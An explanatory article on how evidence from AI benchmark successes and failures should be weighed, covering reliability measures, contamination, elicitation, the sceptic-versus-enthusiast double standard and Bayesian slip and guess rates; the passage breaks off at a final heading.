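# Weighing AI Successes and Failures as Evidence of Capability

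## How an AI system's abilities are tested and inferred

Researchers find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mainly by giving it problems and inferring an ability from the number it gets right. A system may pass a test without having the ability, because the answers happened to be in the text it learned from, or fail despite having it, because it ran out of room to write the answer down. Much of the disagreement about AI progress is about how far successes and failures should each change a reasonable person's mind, and whether both face the same scrutiny. Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in text and produce text.

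### Training

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Small models can have under a billion, and some large ones have over a trillion. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes the usual steps in training a model. Developers first collect text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from the public web. During pretraining, the model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly and has learned grammar, facts and some skill at solving problems. No one writes these in as rules, so they can't be looked up afterwards.

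Developers turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions by training it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on people's judgements of which responses are better. They can also use reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. The model tries a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Many recent models also write out their working before they answer.

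Two things make the resulting model hard to test. The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Companies also often don't disclose the sources of their training text, so an outside tester usually cannot tell whether that text included a given question.

### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the task is to answer the problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct number, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is the percentage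 of answers that match.

Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they began as a tool for funding decisions and grew into the main way of judging models. In the 2010s researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and a decade later company heads were quoting scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to their shareholders. The training data had changed in the meantime. A model that learns from much of the internet may already have been trained on material very similar to the test, which Hardt likens to an exam in which a weaker student has prepared better.

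A score records how one system behaved on particular items under particular conditions. Inferring an ability from it requires an argument that the system would also do well on other items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its numbers are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not show that a model can handle larger ones. GSM8K problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a wrong answer may come from a failure in any of them. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system could do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it did on a given occasion. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. Just over half of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity,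 and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report a result as if it were the ability itself.

### At least once, reliably, or by a general method

A capability claim is a statement of what a system can do, but "can" has three different meanings. "This model can add 300-digit numbers" may mean that the model gets such a sum right at least once, given enough tries. It may also mean that the model gets the sum right nearly every time, or that it uses a method that would work on numbers of any length, like the column addition that schools teach.

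Engineers have standard measures for success at least once and for reliability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all k do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time would then have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 34% chance of succeeding all three times.

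The gap can be much wider than that. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for a range of models that each attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was 17.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on a single attempt and second for 20 successes in a row, so which model looks better can also depend on the claim being tested.

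An average score doesn't show how consistently a model solves each item. If a model attempts ten items four times each and gets 24 of the 40 answers right, it may have solved six items every time and the other four never, or it may have solved nine items on some attempts and none on all four. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar ten-item example to distinguish a model that can no longer do a task from one that still does it on some attempts.

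A general method has no such formula, because the claim reaches past any set of attempts.

### Ten sums

Long addition is a good test of whether a model has learned a general procedure or memorized patterns, because the rule is simple and stays the same as the numbers get longer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) notes that researchers use it for this purpose.

Suppose a model adds ten pairs of random 300-digit numbers. It gets nine of the sums right, and its tenth answer has one digit that is too low by one.

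The first right answer shows that the model can do such a sum at least once. The chance of guessing a 300-digit number correctly is about one in 10^300, and nobody has published that sum for the model to copy. The wrong answer doesn't affect this conclusion.

Whether a model that gets nine of ten sums right counts as reliable depends on the accuracy the user needs. If the user needs 99%, the error is evidence against the model, because a model that accurate would make at least one mistake in ten sums only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). The same result is evidence in the model's favor if 80% is enough. In either case, ten sums is a small sample, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%.

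People argue most about whether the system has a general method. The nine right answers are stronger evidence for a working procedure than for a store of remembered sums. The tenth is only weak evidence against a procedure, because a pupil who knows column addition can make the same mistake by forgetting a carry. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in models, mostly from 2025, on sums of up to 100 digits. Depending on the model, 56% to 92% of the errors were either slipped carries, in columns whose digits summed to 9 or 10, or misalignments, with one number shifted sideways.

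For some models the slipped carries looked like independent accidents. If a model slips with probability p at each risky column, and a sum has n of them, the model gets the sum right with probability (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are risky. A slip rate of 1% would then give the following scores:

| Digits in each number | Risky columns | Sums right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 96% |
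| 100 | 20 | 82% |
| 300 | 60 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 13% |

The procedure is the same in every row, so a steep fall in the score as problems grow is, by itself, weak evidence that the model lacks the procedure. Bie and colleagues interpret their own curves more harshly, concluding that the models resort to error-prone strategies and have found no reliable way to add. That is a fair judgment of reliability, but it doesn't settle whether the models use a general method and sometimes slip in carrying it out.

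Correct answers on a finite set of tests cannot rule out every alternative to the rule being tested. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, illustrate this with an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, proved a similar result for neural networks in which each step can draw on earlier steps, as when a model writes out its working. For any finite set of tests, there is a possible network of this kind that passes them all but gets some longer problem wrong.

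Kripke's argument was about people, though, and by the same argument an accountant's record of correct sums wouldn't prove that the accountant follows the rule for addition. Answers alone never prove a general method, but they can make one more or less probable. Barman and colleagues suggest that a system that follows the rule should get worse gradually, if at all, as the numbers lengthen, whereas the accuracy of one that has learned patterns tied to familiar lengths should collapse just beyond them. In their own addition experiments, accuracy did collapse beyond the longest numbers in the training data. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, showed no such collapse when Mohsenvand tested it on 31 October 2026. It got all 20 sums right at each of 10, 30 and 100 digits, 18 of 20 at 300 and 19 of 20 at 1,000. That pattern fits a general method with occasional slips, though outsiders do not know what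 lengths were in the model's training data.

Certainty requires inspecting the steps themselves. Mohsenvand also built a small model that sees only three cells of a written calculation at a time. Its arithmetic can produce 2,446 different views, and Mohsenvand checked every one. A proof extends the result to numbers of any length, provided the conventional code that moves the view works correctly. Ordinary chatbots do not work within such limits, so testers must rely on samples.

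### The origin of the items and the effort of the testers

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's test items or answers. If someone posts GSM8K problems and solutions on a web page, and a developer's crawler collects the page, the model's GSM8K score is open to doubt. Bean and colleagues warn that this is likely to happen even when developers act in good faith. Researchers have several methods for detecting contamination.

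*Memorization* is producing a stored answer instead of working it out. Contamination makes memorization possible but does not prove that it happened. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100. A model that later gives the right value may have memorized it or calculated it, and the output looks the same either way.

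A *perturbed item* is a known test item that a tester has altered while trying to keep its difficulty the same. For example, a problem about 12 boxes of 8 pencils might become one about 14 crates of 7 oranges. Barman and colleagues paired 214 GSM8K problems with variants of roughly this kind. A model that recites the old answer will get the new problem wrong. The tester still has to check that the difficulty stayed the same, since less convenient numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

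A *fresh item* is a test question that its author either wrote after the developers collected the training data or never published. Sums of two random 300-digit numbers are practically always fresh, because about 10^600 such pairs exist. Test writers can keep other kinds of items fresh by not publishing them. François Chollet wrote 1,000 visual puzzles for the ARC benchmark and kept 200 of them private for testing, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a 2025 lecture.

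*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made many mistakes when Bie and colleagues asked for only a sum, and far fewer when it could write and run a short program. Limits on time and output length also affect results. In Mohsenvand's comparison, a later Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, got 9 of 20 sums right at 1,000 digits, but 8 of its 11 failures were replies that hit the length limit. More effort does not always help. The small model Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of 220 problems when it answered directly and 3 when it reasoned first, because it never finished the other 217.

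### Forecasts and policy

Two 2023 studies of OpenAI's GPT-4 could leave readers with very different expectations of later models. One, by Bubeck and colleagues, was titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The other, *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues, traced some of the model's odd errors to its training in predicting the next word.

The same results can support opposite forecasts. Bie and colleagues concluded from their addition tests that scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem, since the biggest models still made many mistakes, though they granted that tools or focused training could probably repair arithmetic. Someone who took the same errors for independent slips could have expected rapid improvement, because cutting the slip rate per risky column from 1% to 0.01% raises accuracy on 1,000-digit sums from 13% to 98%. Eight months later, GPT-6.1 Sol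 got 19 of 20 such sums right. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the earlier one asked for the answer alone and the later one allowed long written reasoning, but anyone who had planned on the failure lasting would still have been wrong within the year.

Governments and investors face the same problem with more at stake. Mitchell quotes a group of AI scholars who blame misguided policy and investment on sweeping claims drawn from narrow tests. Reading too little into a test can mislead just as badly, and it matters which capability claim a decision rests on. A bank that lets an agent move money without supervision needs reliability, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that, across 15 models, reliability is improving noticeably more slowly than capability. Someone trying to break into the bank can use a model that fails 19 times and succeeds on the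 twentieth. An official who hears only that the model usually fails may put off defences that the bank already needs.

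## The double standard, in both directions

In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in research on automated planning, the solver gets some stacks of blocks and must list the moves that rearrange them into other stacks. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 found correct plans for about 30% of such puzzles. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University then changed the names in the puzzles but kept the rules. In the version described in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". Conventional planning software has no trouble with the new names, but GPT-4 solved only 26 of 600 renamed puzzles, according to a later revision of *PlanBench* (2022), the group's benchmark. *PlanBench* concludes that GPT-4's successes on the ordinary puzzles probably came from pattern matching, since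 reasoning should have worked with the new names too.

That conclusion may well have been right about GPT-4, but arguments of the same form are common in the debate about AI, often with much less testing. They become a case of *asymmetric weighing* when someone accepts failures at face value but believes a success only after ruling out every other explanation. Enthusiasts can do the reverse.

### The argument from an easy failure

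The sceptical argument has four steps, and different evidence bears on each.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| 1. A system with the ability would not fail this easy item. | Capable people failing the same item; slips; awkward answer formats and length limits; better scores after more elicitation |
| 2. This system failed it. | Marking errors; items that have no correct answer |
| 3. So the system lacks the ability. | Nothing separate, as it rests on steps 1 and 2, though inspecting the model's inner workings can sometimes check it directly |
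| 4. So its earlier successes came from something else. | Searches for contamination; perturbed items; fresh items |

Failing a test item proves that a system lacks the ability only if capable systems never fail that item. If they sometimes do, one failure only makes it more probable that the system lacks the ability. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* also tested 50 people, of whom 39 produced a valid plan, and few readers would infer that the other 11 cannot plan.

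A lot also depends on which capability is being claimed. As with the ten sums, a failure hardly matters to the claim that a system succeeds at least once. A failure on an easy item counts heavily against a claim of reliability, but then the argument's last step doesn't follow, because an unreliable solver may still have worked out the puzzles it got right. The argument applies best to claims about a general method.

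Successes can also be evidence against the assumption that a system with an ability would not fail an easy item. Suppose a model fails an easy item but solves hard problems that it cannot have memorized, and testers find no shortcut that would explain the answers. Then the successes came from the ability, so a system with the ability can fail an easy item. A person who treats the assumption as obvious and never lets a success count against it has decided the question before looking at the successes.

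### Two sceptics in their own words

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported that models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" do not automatically learn that B is A. GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for instance, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, compared the result to mathematics, where small odd numbers may seem to support the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime, but "at 9 the game is over." A single failure does refute the claim that a model always draws the reverse inference, but not the claim that it sometimes does, which a single success would establish.

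Kambhampati's March 2024 essay is mostly about the last step, explaining the successes. It describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" and compares them to job candidates who are asked why manhole covers are round. A good answer revealed something about the candidate's reasoning when the question was new, but now it mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

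In June 2025 researchers at Apple published tests in which models failed on longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a pile of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called it "truly embarrassing that LLMs cannot reliably solve Hanoi" and warned that success with four discs could fool people into thinking the model had a general solution. The post concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that people invented computers to do better. That is a fair demand to make of a product, but if many people who can reason fail at eight discs, then the same failure is weak evidence that a system can't reason.

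### Ways of discounting success

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) accuse the research field as a whole of a double standard. Psychologists have long known that performance can overstate or understate competence. A student may pass a test by cheating, for example, or fail from anxiety despite knowing the material. Researchers allow for both possibilities with people. With language models, Millière and Rathkopf write, researchers infer competence from performance "in only one direction", from bad performance to a lack of competence. They suspect that the motive is a reasonable wish to avoid crediting machines with human qualities too readily, but they think one bias is a poor way to correct another.

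The published wording is too strong. In an earlier version, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) claimed only that researchers apply the distinction "almost exclusively" to successes, and even that is an impression, not a count of papers. Both versions describe several studies that defend a model's competence after a failure by pointing to auxiliary factors, such as an unfair test format, so some researchers do apply the distinction to failures too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) makes a narrower and better-supported complaint about theoretical linguistics, that critics have used the distinction to dismiss models too early.

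In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro goes further and argues that some critics define real intelligence so that certain candidates can never qualify, and anything they do well is dismissed as imitation. Gilestro calls this the "mimicry trap." The historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that printers doubted she had written them. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned Wheatley and vouched for her authorship. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as "below the dignity of criticism." Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because his verdict rested on who Wheatley was.

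Gilestro explicitly limits this comparison to the reasoning in the two cases. Wheatley was a human being whose personhood others denied in order to justify enslaving her, whereas the moral status of language models is uncertain, and Gilestro calls the two moral situations incommensurable. Gilestro also does not claim that language models are conscious.

The argument is convincing against anyone who cannot name a result that would change their mind. It is much weaker against worries about contamination, which Gilestro calls "unfalsifiable by design" and likens to holding Wheatley's education against her. Gilestro is right that nobody discounts a human expert for having learned from books, but teachers do discount the mark of a student who saw the exam paper beforehand. Kambhampati's manhole example applies that same standard to machines. Researchers can also test for contamination, as Gilestro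 later acknowledges when discussing a team that searched a model's written reasoning for signs that it had retrieved published proofs.

People can also underrate an AI's success because they compare it with too high a human standard. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this *anthropofabulation*, which means defining a mental capacity in human terms while exaggerating how well humans perform. Buckner takes the idea from research on animals. In some comparisons of children with chimpanzees, the child sat on a caregiver's lap while the chimpanzee faced a stranger through Plexiglas, and researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance didn't depend on such help.

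Buckner's main AI example is the complaint that neural networks need millions of pictures to learn what a child learns from one toy. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a toy supplies 6,000 to 7,200 views from changing angles. The brain then replays and recombines its memories during sleep. Buckner concludes that it might be fair to count the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples. Buckner deliberately leaves language out of the discussion, but the idea is easy to extend to chatbots. Before deciding what a model's failure on a puzzle means, a tester can give the same puzzle to people under the same conditions.

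### Ways of discounting failure

Enthusiasts make the reverse argument. They reason that a system without the ability would not pass a particular hard item, so a system that passes has the ability, and its failures came from something else. In the same post as the remark about odd numbers, Marcus complained that "people are often impressed by successes" and give far too little thought to failures. The complaint is sound, but the post makes the opposite error by letting one kind of failure outweigh everything else.

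The enthusiast's mistake is easiest to make with company announcements, because the company chooses the test and the headline number. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos built a working attack on a test version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, in 72% of attempts. Nearly all those attacks used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%. Repeating only the first number greatly overstates how widely the skill applied, but treating 4.4% as the real result is the sceptic's mistake, since the model did exploit the two bugs.

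People can also supply part of a success. Kambhampati compares some demonstrations to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. A user who knows the right plan tells the model to try again until its plan is right, then credits the model and leaves out the wrong attempts.

The double standard also appears when people excuse failures. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, skimmed the Apple paper in June 2025, grouped its puzzles with other trick questions, and noted that they can grow until a model runs out of room for its answer. Willison had seen what looked like good rebuttals and "didn't feel it worth digging into." The length limit is a plausible explanation, and Willison openly said he hadn't checked it. Still, someone who dismissed a success after skimming the paper would look careless,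 and the same standard should apply to dismissing a failure.

Two readers replied to Marcus's post on the Apple paper that a chatbot had solved the puzzle for them, one with eight discs and the other with nine. The reader with nine discs added that it had worked only at off-peak times. These reports refute the claim that no model can solve the puzzle, but Marcus had said that models could not solve it *reliably*.

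Blaming the prompt for a failure is a guess until someone shows that the model succeeds with a better prompt that doesn't give away the answer. If the failure is instead blamed on an outdated model, a newer model's success doesn't show what the older one could do, but it does count against anyone who used the old failure to predict a lasting limit. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point against Marcus, observing that the models kept improving while Marcus went on mocking their mistakes. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that this was true but limited.

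### Reasonable doubt and changed standards

Treating successes and failures differently is sometimes correct. A right answer to a famous riddle deserves more suspicion than a right answer to a random 300-digit sum, because only the riddle's answer is likely to be in the training data. Such suspicion is justified when there is a specific reason for it and some result could remove it.

Kambhampati's group largely met that standard. It named a rival explanation, retrieval, and devised a test on which retrieval and planning should give different results. It reported the models' scores with the prompt style that suited them better. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the group ran the test again and reported the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). Kambhampati is less fair in one remark in his essay. He allows that further training on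 planning problems might improve the models' plans, but says it would only turn planning into retrieval. Under that rule, no improvement from such training could count as evidence of planning, although testers could easily check whether it carried over to unfamiliar problems.

Later models did much better with unfamiliar names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on ordinary and renamed versions of tasks from a planning competition. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks and no renamed ones, as the retrieval explanation predicts. GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary tasks and 152 renamed ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in an update, solved only seven fewer renamed tasks than ordinary ones across the four types of problem that it did not recognize under their new names. Anyone who took GPT-4.1's zero as evidence of retrieval should take the later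 results as evidence against retrieval in the newer models.

*Moving the goalposts* means changing the test after a system has passed it. This fault differs from asymmetric weighing because a person can believe every reported success and still keep asking for a harder one. Gilestro gives the example of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It was the standard test of machine intelligence for decades, and critics largely dropped it once models began to pass. Dropping a test can be legitimate, because a system's passing may reveal that the test was poor. But a critic who drops it for that reason must also withdraw any conclusions drawn from earlier machines' failures.

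The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once machines can do it. Gilestro quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people began to call chess mere calculation. The argument was over the word "intelligence", but both sides could agree about what Deep Blue could do.

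### Biased assimilation

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) concluded that people with strong opinions tend to accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so neither side's evidence always had the better method.

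Supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated how convincing two studies were, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave an average of 1.4 to the study that found deterrence and −1.8 to the opposing study, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found a likely reason for this, which is that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and search harder for flaws in them.

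The 1979 experiment is also famous for finding that reading the same mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart. That result has held up badly. The original design had no control group and relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that real polarization happens but is infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people and got similar ratings of the studies. But when they randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received, so people can apparently criticize a study and still learn from it.

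None of these experiments tested AI researchers, and students picked for their firm views on the death penalty are a poor stand-in for them. A harsh rating also doesn't prove bias. If someone has good reasons for a belief, a result that contradicts it is more likely to contain a mistake, so it makes sense to look harder for one. The experiments also found the tendency on both sides, so they don't show whether AI's sceptics or its enthusiasts are closer to the truth. A direct test would be to give AI researchers identical descriptions of an evaluation, tell half of them that the model passed and half that it failed, and compare their opinions of the method.

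## How much one success and one failure should count

A tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, and the model then gets one right. The tester can update that estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The formula uses the starting 50%, the chance that a capable model would fail, and the chance that an incapable one would pass.

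### Slip rates and guess rates

The *slip rate*, s, is the chance that a system with the ability gets an item wrong, so such a system gets the item right with probability 1 − s. The *guess rate*, g, is the chance that a system without the ability gets the item right by luck, memory or a shortcut (a cue in the test that gives away the answer).

Let A stand for "the system has the ability". By Bayes' rule, after a right answer:

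P(A | right) = P(A) × (1 − s) / P(right)

P(not A | right) = P(not A) × g / P(right)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(right), which is the same in both:

odds after the result = odds before the result × (1 − s)/g

The last term is the *likelihood ratio* of a success, which is how many times more likely a right answer is if the system has the ability than if it lacks it. The same steps give s/(1 − g) for a failure. A ratio above 1 raises the tester's confidence, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

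Both rates come from educational testing. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, modelled how students acquire skills step by step. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* lists the model's four parameters: the chance that the student knows the skill at the start, the guess rate, the slip rate, and the chance of learning the skill at each step. A language model's weights don't change during testing, so if each question goes into a new conversation, the chance of learning is zero and only the formula above remains.

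Many test items need several skills at once. One model for such items is DINA, which Gu and Xu (2017) credit to Junker and Sijtsma in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*. In the model, a student who has every skill an item requires gets it right unless they slip, and a student who lacks any of those skills gets it wrong unless they guess correctly. A student who knows fractions but not percentages therefore has no better chance on an item that needs both than a student who knows neither.

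Researchers now apply models of this family to AI. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fitted one to the answers of 3,811 language models on 9,523 items. The fitted model could estimate a new language model's benchmark scores from its answers to 20 well-chosen items about as accurately as from its answers to 100 random ones, so some items are far more informative than others.

### Four tests

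The table starts from 50% each time. The rates are invented, but each row stands for a common situation.

| Test | Slip rate | Guess rate | Ratio for a success | Ratio for a failure | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 10% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.125 (1/8) | 82% | 11% |
| Half the items leaked | 10% | 55% | 1.64 | 0.22 | 62% | 18% |
| Awkward format | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 71% | 38% |
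| Open research problem | 95% | 0.01% | 500 | 0.95 | 99.8% | 49% |

On the ordinary test, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, even though the test is fair. Capable systems rarely fail it, but incapable ones pass a fifth of the time.

In the second row, half the items were in the training data, and a system without the ability gets 90% of those right from memory. Its overall guess rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A success raises the tester's confidence that the system has the ability only from 50% to 62%, so the suspicion of a leak does justify discounting successes heavily. Failures also become slightly weaker evidence, because systems without the ability fail less often.

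A tester who finds out which items leaked can ignore the results on those items instead of discounting every result. Capable and incapable systems both succeed on leaked items 90% of the time, so neither a success nor a failure helps distinguish them. On the other items, successes and failures have the full weight shown in the first row.

In the third row, capable systems often fail the test for an unrelated reason, such as a limit on answer length, so a success counts for more than a failure.

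The weights of a success and a failure differ most in the last row. A capable system solves such a problem in 5% of attempts and an incapable one in 0.01%, so one success is very strong evidence of capability, while one failure is only weak evidence against it. It would take about 121 failures, on separate problems of the same kind, to cancel one success.

It is therefore often correct to give a success and a failure different weights. When neither the slip rate nor the guess rate is above 50%, a failure counts for more if the slip rate is lower, and a success counts for more if the guess rate is lower.

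A dispute about a success should mostly be about the guess rate, and a dispute about a failure should mostly be about the slip rate. On the ordinary test, cutting the slip rate from 10% to 1% makes a failure ten times as strong as evidence (its ratio falls from 1/8 to 1/80), but only raises the ratio for a success from 4.5 to 4.95. Cutting the guess rate from 20% to 2% makes a success ten times as strong and hardly affects a failure. Sceptics who weigh successes and failures asymmetrically investigate the guess rate but assume the slip rate is zero, and enthusiasts who do so investigate the slip rate but assume the guess rate is zero.

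Failing an easy item can still be good evidence that a system lacks a capability. Suppose capable systems pass the item 99% of the time and incapable ones pass it 90% of the time. If the tester starts with a 50% estimate that the system is capable, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and raises the estimate to 52%, while a failure has a ratio of 1/10 and lowers it to 9%. The failure counts this heavily only if capable systems really do pass 99% of the time. In the block-stacking study described earlier, 11 of 50 people failed to produce a valid plan. If all 50 were able to plan, the slip rate was 22%. Almost nobody would produce a valid plan by chance, so the guess rate is close to zero and a failure multiplies the odds by about 0.22. That lowers a 50% estimate to 18%, a large change that still leaves real doubt.

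### Claims about reliability

For a claim about reliability, the tester compares two success rates instead of the presence and absence of an ability. For example, a user may need a model that is right 99% of the time and worry that it is right only 80% of the time. A pass is about 1.24 times as likely from the 99% model as from the 80% model (0.99/0.80), while a failure is 20 times as likely from the 80% model (0.20/0.01). One failure therefore offsets about 14 passes.

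| Result on ten items | Calculation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passes | 1.2375^10 | about 8 to 1 for 99% |
| Nine passes, one failure | 1.2375^9 × (1/20) | about 3 to 1 for 80% |
| Seven passes, three failures | 1.2375^7 × (1/20)^3 | about 1,800 to 1 for 80% |

The middle row shows the result of the ten sums discussed at the start. A perfect score on ten items is only moderate evidence of 99% reliability, because a model that is right 80% of the time would get one about once in nine tries. Three failures practically rule out 99%, but they don't show that reliability is exactly 80%, since 70% would fit them even better.

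These weights reverse for the claim that a model can do something at least once, as they did with the ten sums. A model that succeeds once in ten tries, without luck or copying, has proved that it can do the task, but its nine failures all but rule out 99% reliability. A critic who points to the failures and an enthusiast who points to the success may both be weighing the evidence correctly if they are judging different claims.

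A claim that a system has a general method falls between these cases. A 300-digit sum is practically impossible to guess, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is the slip rate, which was 45% for a system that slips on 1% of risky columns. One wrong sum therefore lowers a tester's confidence in the claim from 50% to 31%. A correct sum nearly rules out luck and stored answers, but it doesn't rule out a procedure that works only up to 300 digits.

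### Conservation of expected evidence

The weights can be as unequal as the test makes them, but they cannot be chosen separately. Before a test, the tester can write down how probable each result is and what they would believe after each one. The average of those later beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the results, must equal what the tester believes now. This follows in two steps from the definition of conditional probability:

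P(A) = P(A and right) + P(A and wrong)

P(A) = P(A | right) × P(right) + P(A | wrong) × P(wrong)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, calls the rule "conservation of expected evidence" in an essay of the same name. According to LessWrong's reference page, it is a case of the law of total expectation.

The test with leaked items can be used to check that the beliefs after each result, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the starting belief. Starting from 50%, the chance of a right answer is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 72.5%, and the chance of a wrong one is 27.5%. Before rounding, the belief was 62.07% after a right answer and 18.18% after a wrong one. The weighted average is 0.725 × 62.07% + 0.275 × 18.18% = 45% + 5% = 50%.

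Anyone who would become less confident after a failure must therefore become more confident after a success. The ratios lead to the same conclusion. If a success counts for nothing, then 1 − s = g, so s = 1 − g and a failure counts for nothing either. A sceptic can say that a success on a leaked test is weak evidence of capability, but cannot say that it is no evidence and still treat a failure on that test as strong evidence against the capability.

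A success and a failure can change the tester's belief by very different amounts, as long as the larger change is proportionally less probable. On the open research problem, a success raises the tester's belief by almost 50 percentage points and a failure lowers it by about 1.3, but the failure is 39 times as probable.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from 1631, when the priest Friedrich Spee described how courts condemned accused witches. Courts took a woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, since witches were known for putting on a bold front. An observer at any one trial would hear only one of these arguments, and so might not notice that the opposite behavior would also have counted against her. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

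Someone who attributes a model's pass to memorized answers, but would have said after a failure that it cannot reason, is arguing in the same way as someone who credits the model for every pass and blames the prompt for every failure.

A tester can legitimately change the guess rate after seeing a result, for example after finding the solution to a solved puzzle on a popular website. But the tester must look up the failed puzzles as well. If a failed puzzle had also leaked, an incapable system would probably have passed it from memory, so the failure loses most of its weight. A tester who searches only after successes can expect to become more sceptical on average, whatever the model can do, which breaks the rule against expecting evidence to shift one's view in a particular direction.

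### When nobody knows the rates

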